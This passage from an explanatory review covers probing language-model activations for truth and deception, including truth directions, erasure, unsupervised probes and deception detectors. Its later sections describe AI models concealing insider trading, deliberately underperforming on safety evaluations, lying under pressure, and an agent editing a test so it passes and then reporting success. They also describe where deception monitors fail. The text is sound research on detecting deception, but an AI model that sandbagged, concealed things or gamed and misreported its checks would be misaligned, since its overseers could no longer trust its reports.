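Grant and colleagues found the same problem in three common types of intervention on real models, including edits along a difference in means. They point out that such a shift is often harmless, for example when the direction in which the activation moved has no effect on later layers. It is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary text never uses. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated such a case in 2023. Checking that the output changes as expected is therefore not enough. Researchers can also compare edited activations with natural ones, and Grant and colleagues reduced the difference by adding a penalty for it when fitting the intervention.

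A second problem is that an edit can remove properties that correlate with the intended one. For example, a word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the correct labels again and retraining its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information. A full recovery is less informative, because the retrained step may have learned to compensate for other losses.

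Erasure can also leave part of the property behind within subgroups. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then tested a classifier that predicts the person's profession. The typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. One likely reason is that the edit makes the average vectors for men and women equal across all biographies, but not within individual professions such as nursing or surgery. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes these two goals and studies erasure within each class of the main task.

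Nonlinear edits could remove more of a property than linear ones, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may also cause more unintended damage. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring both sides of this trade-off. Completeness, C, is how fully an edit changes the intended property, and selectivity, S, is how well it preserves others (a different measure from the selectivity of a probe). Both range from 0 to 1, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

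reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability of 0. One that changes the property completely but preserves only half of the rest has a reliability of 0.67. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) still uses these scores to compare interventions on models such as Llama 3 8B. The scores are useful for ranking methods, but they depend on probes, so they can't detect damage to a property that nobody probed.

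## True and false statements from first plot to intervention

When a language model outputs a false statement, the text alone often doesn't reveal whether the model lacks the fact. If a direction in the activations separated true statements from false ones, researchers could compare what a model writes with what it represents as true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a direction in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Beginners now often replicate the study because it progresses from a scatter plot to an edit that changes the model's answer.

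### Statements that are easy to label

Marks and Tegmark used "truth" to mean only factual accuracy and chose statements simple enough that the models can very probably classify them correctly. Each dataset has one topic and one sentence pattern. In the city dataset, each country appears in the same proportion of false statements as of true ones, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than false.

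True statements also tend to be more probable as text, so a probe could appear to detect truth when it detects only probability. Negation separates truth from probability. For example, Llama 2 70B assigns the highest probability of any country to France after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. The table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that this model assigns to its text.

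| Dataset | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Baghdad is not in China." | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish words | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'." | −0.89 |

Other datasets compared numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") or joined two city statements with "and" or "or". As a further check, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 non-factual texts, each ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. A probe trained on these texts learns to detect probable text but learns nothing about facts.

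### The plot and the position

For the plots, Marks and Tegmark saved the activation at each statement's full stop, from layer 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups along the first two principal components. Truth therefore accounts for much of the variation in these activations, partly because the statements within each dataset differ in little else. When they used the last word instead, some plots grouped the statements by that word, so those ending in "China" appeared together whether or not they were true.

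Plots of two datasets at once were less tidy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated cleanly for both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one kind would label the other backwards. In the largest model, the two directions agreed. A similar change occurred across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, where the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

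Marks and Tegmark suggested that the early direction represents something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China". A feature for association therefore correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark used patching to find where the model holds the information that affects its answer. Their prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on this prompt and on a version with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probability of TRUE rose relative to FALSE when they replaced activations at the city's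 name, at the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), or at the end of the prompt, where the model was already computing its answer.

The end of the statement is the natural place to look for truth, since the model has processed the whole claim by then. Patching alone can show that information there matters, but not that it represents truth. In the largest model, information at the full stop mattered for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

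### Do truth probes transfer?

A direction for truth should work on topics and sentence patterns that the probe was not trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. The topics have almost nothing in common, so this is good evidence of a shared feature. Probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

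Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that an earlier truth probe could not handle statements containing "not". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such failures came more from the models than from the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, using six topics and eight Llama models. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

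| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

Transfer clearly improved with the more capable models, but the test was lenient because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. A control using Llama 3.1 8B with random weights was more convincing. Probes on it scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. Part-of-speech probes had done well even on an untrained network, but truth depends on facts that a model can learn only from training.

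Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, but the choice of layer matters a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe for plain city statements was almost perfect from layer 4, but on negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it called nearly every true statement false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

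A description that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 explains the reversal. In simplified form, the activation at the end of a statement is

h = μ + τ · g + τ · s · p

where μ is the average activation, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and s is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and p is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. In plain statements, s is always +1, so τ and τ · s are identical and no amount of such data can tell a probe which one it has learned. The product is the same pattern that hid the colour of Othello discs from linear probes. Training on plain and negated statements together removes the ambiguity, and this improved transfer for Marks and Tegmark too.

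Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the flipping one. Bürger and colleagues had found the two directions at layer 12, and Bao and colleagues used the same layer for this model before instruction training. Some of the failures on negations may therefore come from reading the model at too early a layer.

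Transfer also weakened as the statements required more steps. Poulis and colleagues tested statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version, which needs no real counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. The researchers didn't check whether the model itself could judge these statements correctly. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to the model, because a model that can't do the sum has no truth value for a probe to detect.

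Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement made the probe directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to those found without the question. With the question, probes trained on arithmetic also transferred better to facts about cities.

These results are consistent with many simple statements sharing a direction in the later layers of capable models, but not with a universal direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained to predict words would develop such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so the accuracy of the text so far helps predict what follows. The paper's one-layer model, trained on artificial data with this property, first memorised individual facts and only much later separated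 true from false linearly.

### Equal scores, different directions

Two linear probes can classify the same statements almost equally well and still point in quite different directions. For two classes that vary around their averages in the same way, with covariance matrix Σ, the direction that separates them best is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds this direction if the data are normally distributed and unlimited. A difference-in-means probe uses μ₁ − μ₀ without the correction by Σ⁻¹.

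Suppose the average true statement is at (6, 0) and the average false one at (−6, 0). The activations also contain a nuisance feature, such as how famous the city is, which varies equally in both classes. It has variance 2 and moves the activation along (2, 1). Adding independent noise with variance 1 to each entry gives

Σ = 2 · [4, 2; 2, 1] + [1, 0; 0, 1] = [9, 4; 4, 3]

where a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. The difference in means is (12, 0), so this probe reads only the first entry. Multiplying (12, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives a vector along (3, −4), which is 53° away. As in the pun example, the best probe subtracts the second entry, here to cancel the effect of fame.

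| | Difference in means | Best separating direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, scaled to length 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Distance from each class average to the cut-off | 6 | 3.6 |
| Standard deviation along the direction | 3 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 99.9% |

The corrected direction is better for reading new statements of the same kind, but the correction depends on the second entry varying with fame. If that entry varies for another reason in a different dataset, the correction adds errors instead of removing them. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the corrected probe only on data like the training data.

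The effect of an intervention depends on where the edit moves the activation. Adding the difference in means moves the average false statement from (−6, 0) to the average true one at (6, 0), so any weighted sum a later layer computes has its value for an average true statement. An edit along another probe's direction, (0.6, −0.8), that raises that probe's score by the same amount adds (4.32, −5.76) and ends at (−1.68, −5.76). That probe gives this point the score of an average true statement, but a later layer that uses only the first entry gets −1.68, which is still on the false side.

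The difference in means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the classes. If true statements in the training data are also more probable as text, the edit makes a statement both "truer" and more probable. Correcting by Σ⁻¹ doesn't reliably solve this, since neither method can separate two properties that always occur together.

### Shifting the model's answer

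Marks and Tegmark tested the directions by adding them to activations at the end of false statements and subtracting them for true ones. They then measured how this changed the model's preference for answering TRUE over FALSE. All the test statements were about Spanish words, while the probes had been trained on other topics. The effect on false statements is

effect = (preference after the edit − preference before) / (preference for true statements − preference for false ones)

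For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the edit raises the average for false statements to 0.5, the effect is 1.1 / 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means the edit raises that average to 0.8, the same as for true statements.

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
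|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
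| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means was far more effective than logistic regression, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression trained on cities was slightly better at turning true into false.

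The last row weakens the case that these edits change the model's representation of truth. A direction learned from text without any facts moved the smaller model's answers from false to true more effectively than the one learned from number comparisons (0.70 against 0.26). Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but noted that truth and text probability are almost perfectly correlated for statements about Spanish words. The edits could work partly by making a statement seem more plausible. Repeating the test on negated Spanish statements would help check this, because an edit towards plausibility should push those answers the wrong way.

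The study also can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, since every statement in the main datasets is uncontroversial.

### Finding truth without labels

Labels are a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows and people don't. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses only the logic of yes-or-no questions. Each question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

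[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the uninformative solution of giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Reversing all the probabilities gives an equally good solution, so the method doesn't determine which side is "true".

One easy solution is to detect the word "Yes", which makes p⁺ always 1 and p⁻ always 0. To prevent this, the method first subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, does the same for the "No" versions, and rescales both sets. This removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

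Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency requirement. Suppose half of the questions mention a city. A probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for those questions, and the reverse for the others. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always confident, so the penalty is zero, even though it detects only whether a question mentions a city. They also found that unsupervised methods sometimes learned the most prominent feature instead of knowledge.

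The method can still work when truth is the main difference within each pair. Marks and Tegmark used it on statements paired with their negations, and in the larger models it classified about as well as supervised probes. But people usually need labelled examples to know that truth is the main difference. Checking for consistency also can't distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe, a problem Farquhar and colleagues expect to persist in future methods.

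### From false statements to deception

A false statement isn't deceptive if the model believes it, and a true one can be misleading, so a deception probe needs different training data from a truth probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced, which uses contrasting instructions. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supply the same factual sentence as its response in both cases. They train a logistic-regression probe to predict from the response's activations which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens, so in one example the probe gets the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the sentence true or false.

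Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, such as when the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

Even so, most alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose 100 of a million responses are deceptive. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

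The same recipe did less well when Natarajan and colleagues later applied it to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984, in a game where the model was told to lie, to 0.374, on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It truthfully admitted a safety problem, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

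The activations did contain the information needed. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, though these probes may rely on details of their own dataset. To find out what limited transfer, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the layer for 2.7%. Layer matters much more for simple truth probes, but the 2,000 probes covered only three layers, between the middle of the model and about three quarters of its depth.

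They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because they chose and tested the probes on the same data. When they chose the best probe on one half of a dataset and tested the probes on the other half, the same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes were partly real.

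Natarajan and colleagues concluded that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the text, but the large effect of the instructions doesn't establish this. If the probes instead detected which role the model had been told to play, they would depend on the instructions just as much. That would also explain the alarms about fiction and the honest spokesperson.

Two preprints show how much the variety of the training data matters. *Rift* (2026) trained each probe on honest and false answers about one subject (geography, science or history) in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Every probe scored perfectly on the other two subjects. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template used to produce the lies. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on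 standard tests became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles restored the average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles not used in training. As with negations, the remedy was to vary the training data so that the wrong feature no longer predicted the label.

### Which tokens carry the signal?

A truth probe usually reads one activation, at the full stop. A deceptive response may run to hundreds of tokens, and the signal could be in one sentence or in all of them. Most probes for longer texts combine the tokens with a weighted sum:

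score = Σ aₜ (v · hₜ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, v is the probe's direction, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. A last-token probe puts all the weight on the final token, which assumes that attention has gathered the relevant information there. An averaged probe gives every token the same weight, which assumes that the signal is spread through the text. An attention-weighted probe learns a second direction, q, and gives more weight to tokens with a high value of q · hₜ, so it can emphasize different positions in different texts. Because its weights depend on the activations, it is more flexible than a linear probe and more able to learn the task itself.

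Suppose a response has 50 tokens, and each token's score has independent noise with standard deviation 1. If every token has a signal of 1, averaging keeps the signal at 1 and reduces the noise to 0.14, while the last token alone has as much noise as signal. If instead a single token in the middle has a signal of 5, averaging shrinks the signal to 0.1, below the noise of 0.14. The last token has none of this signal unless attention has copied it there. An attention-weighted probe could still detect it if the middle token stands out along q.

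EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared averaged, last-token and attention-weighted probes on two small Gemma models. Averaged probes generally did better than last-token probes on one collection of datasets, which included news topics, product reviews and attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules. Last-token probes generally did better on a second collection, taken from earlier work on individual neurons. Attention-weighted probes with eight sets of weights mostly beat averaged probes on the first collection, but were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second. This is surprising, because an attention-weighted probe can imitate a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token. It probably failed to learn to do this reliably from the data.

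The training method also affected the comparison, because averaged probes did better with one optimisation algorithm than with another. So no choice of tokens is best in general, and a low score from one kind of probe may mean only that it used the wrong tokens. For deception, though, Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in scores. Their probes learn from an instruction that precedes the whole response, so it may influence every token.

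### What counts as a deceptive example?

A deception probe's score measures how well the probe agrees with the labels, so the score is only as meaningful as the labels. In the Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody yet has enough examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest. Chughtai had also co-written the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

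The concern here is strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Much behaviour that looks deceptive is simpler. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the situation, for example by making the other person suspicious, and check whether the behaviour adapts.

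Role-play is a more common problem. Models rarely deceive without encouragement, so researchers put them in fictional situations. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label the answer dishonest, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, since the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

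A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to say so under most questioning. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, it almost always went back to identifying as Gemini when asked to stop role-playing. If the model believed it was Qwen, labelling "I am Qwen" as a lie would be wrong, and a truth probe that failed to flag the statement might be working correctly.

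Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. Testing for statements that the model knows to be false avoids the question of intent, but researchers still need to know what the model believes in that context. Some examples are easy to label because the model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to deceive. However, a probe tested only on those examples may detect the written plan and miss deception when no plan is written. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, but they must then verify that the model holds it.

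They were more hopeful about studying models that act as well as talk, because a model's actions can contradict its statements. If a software agent edits a test to make it pass and then reports that it passed, the edit is evidence of what the agent knew. Even then, the behaviour may be a habit from training rather than a plan. Probes trained on role-play might still detect strategic deception, but testing this requires confirmed examples of it.
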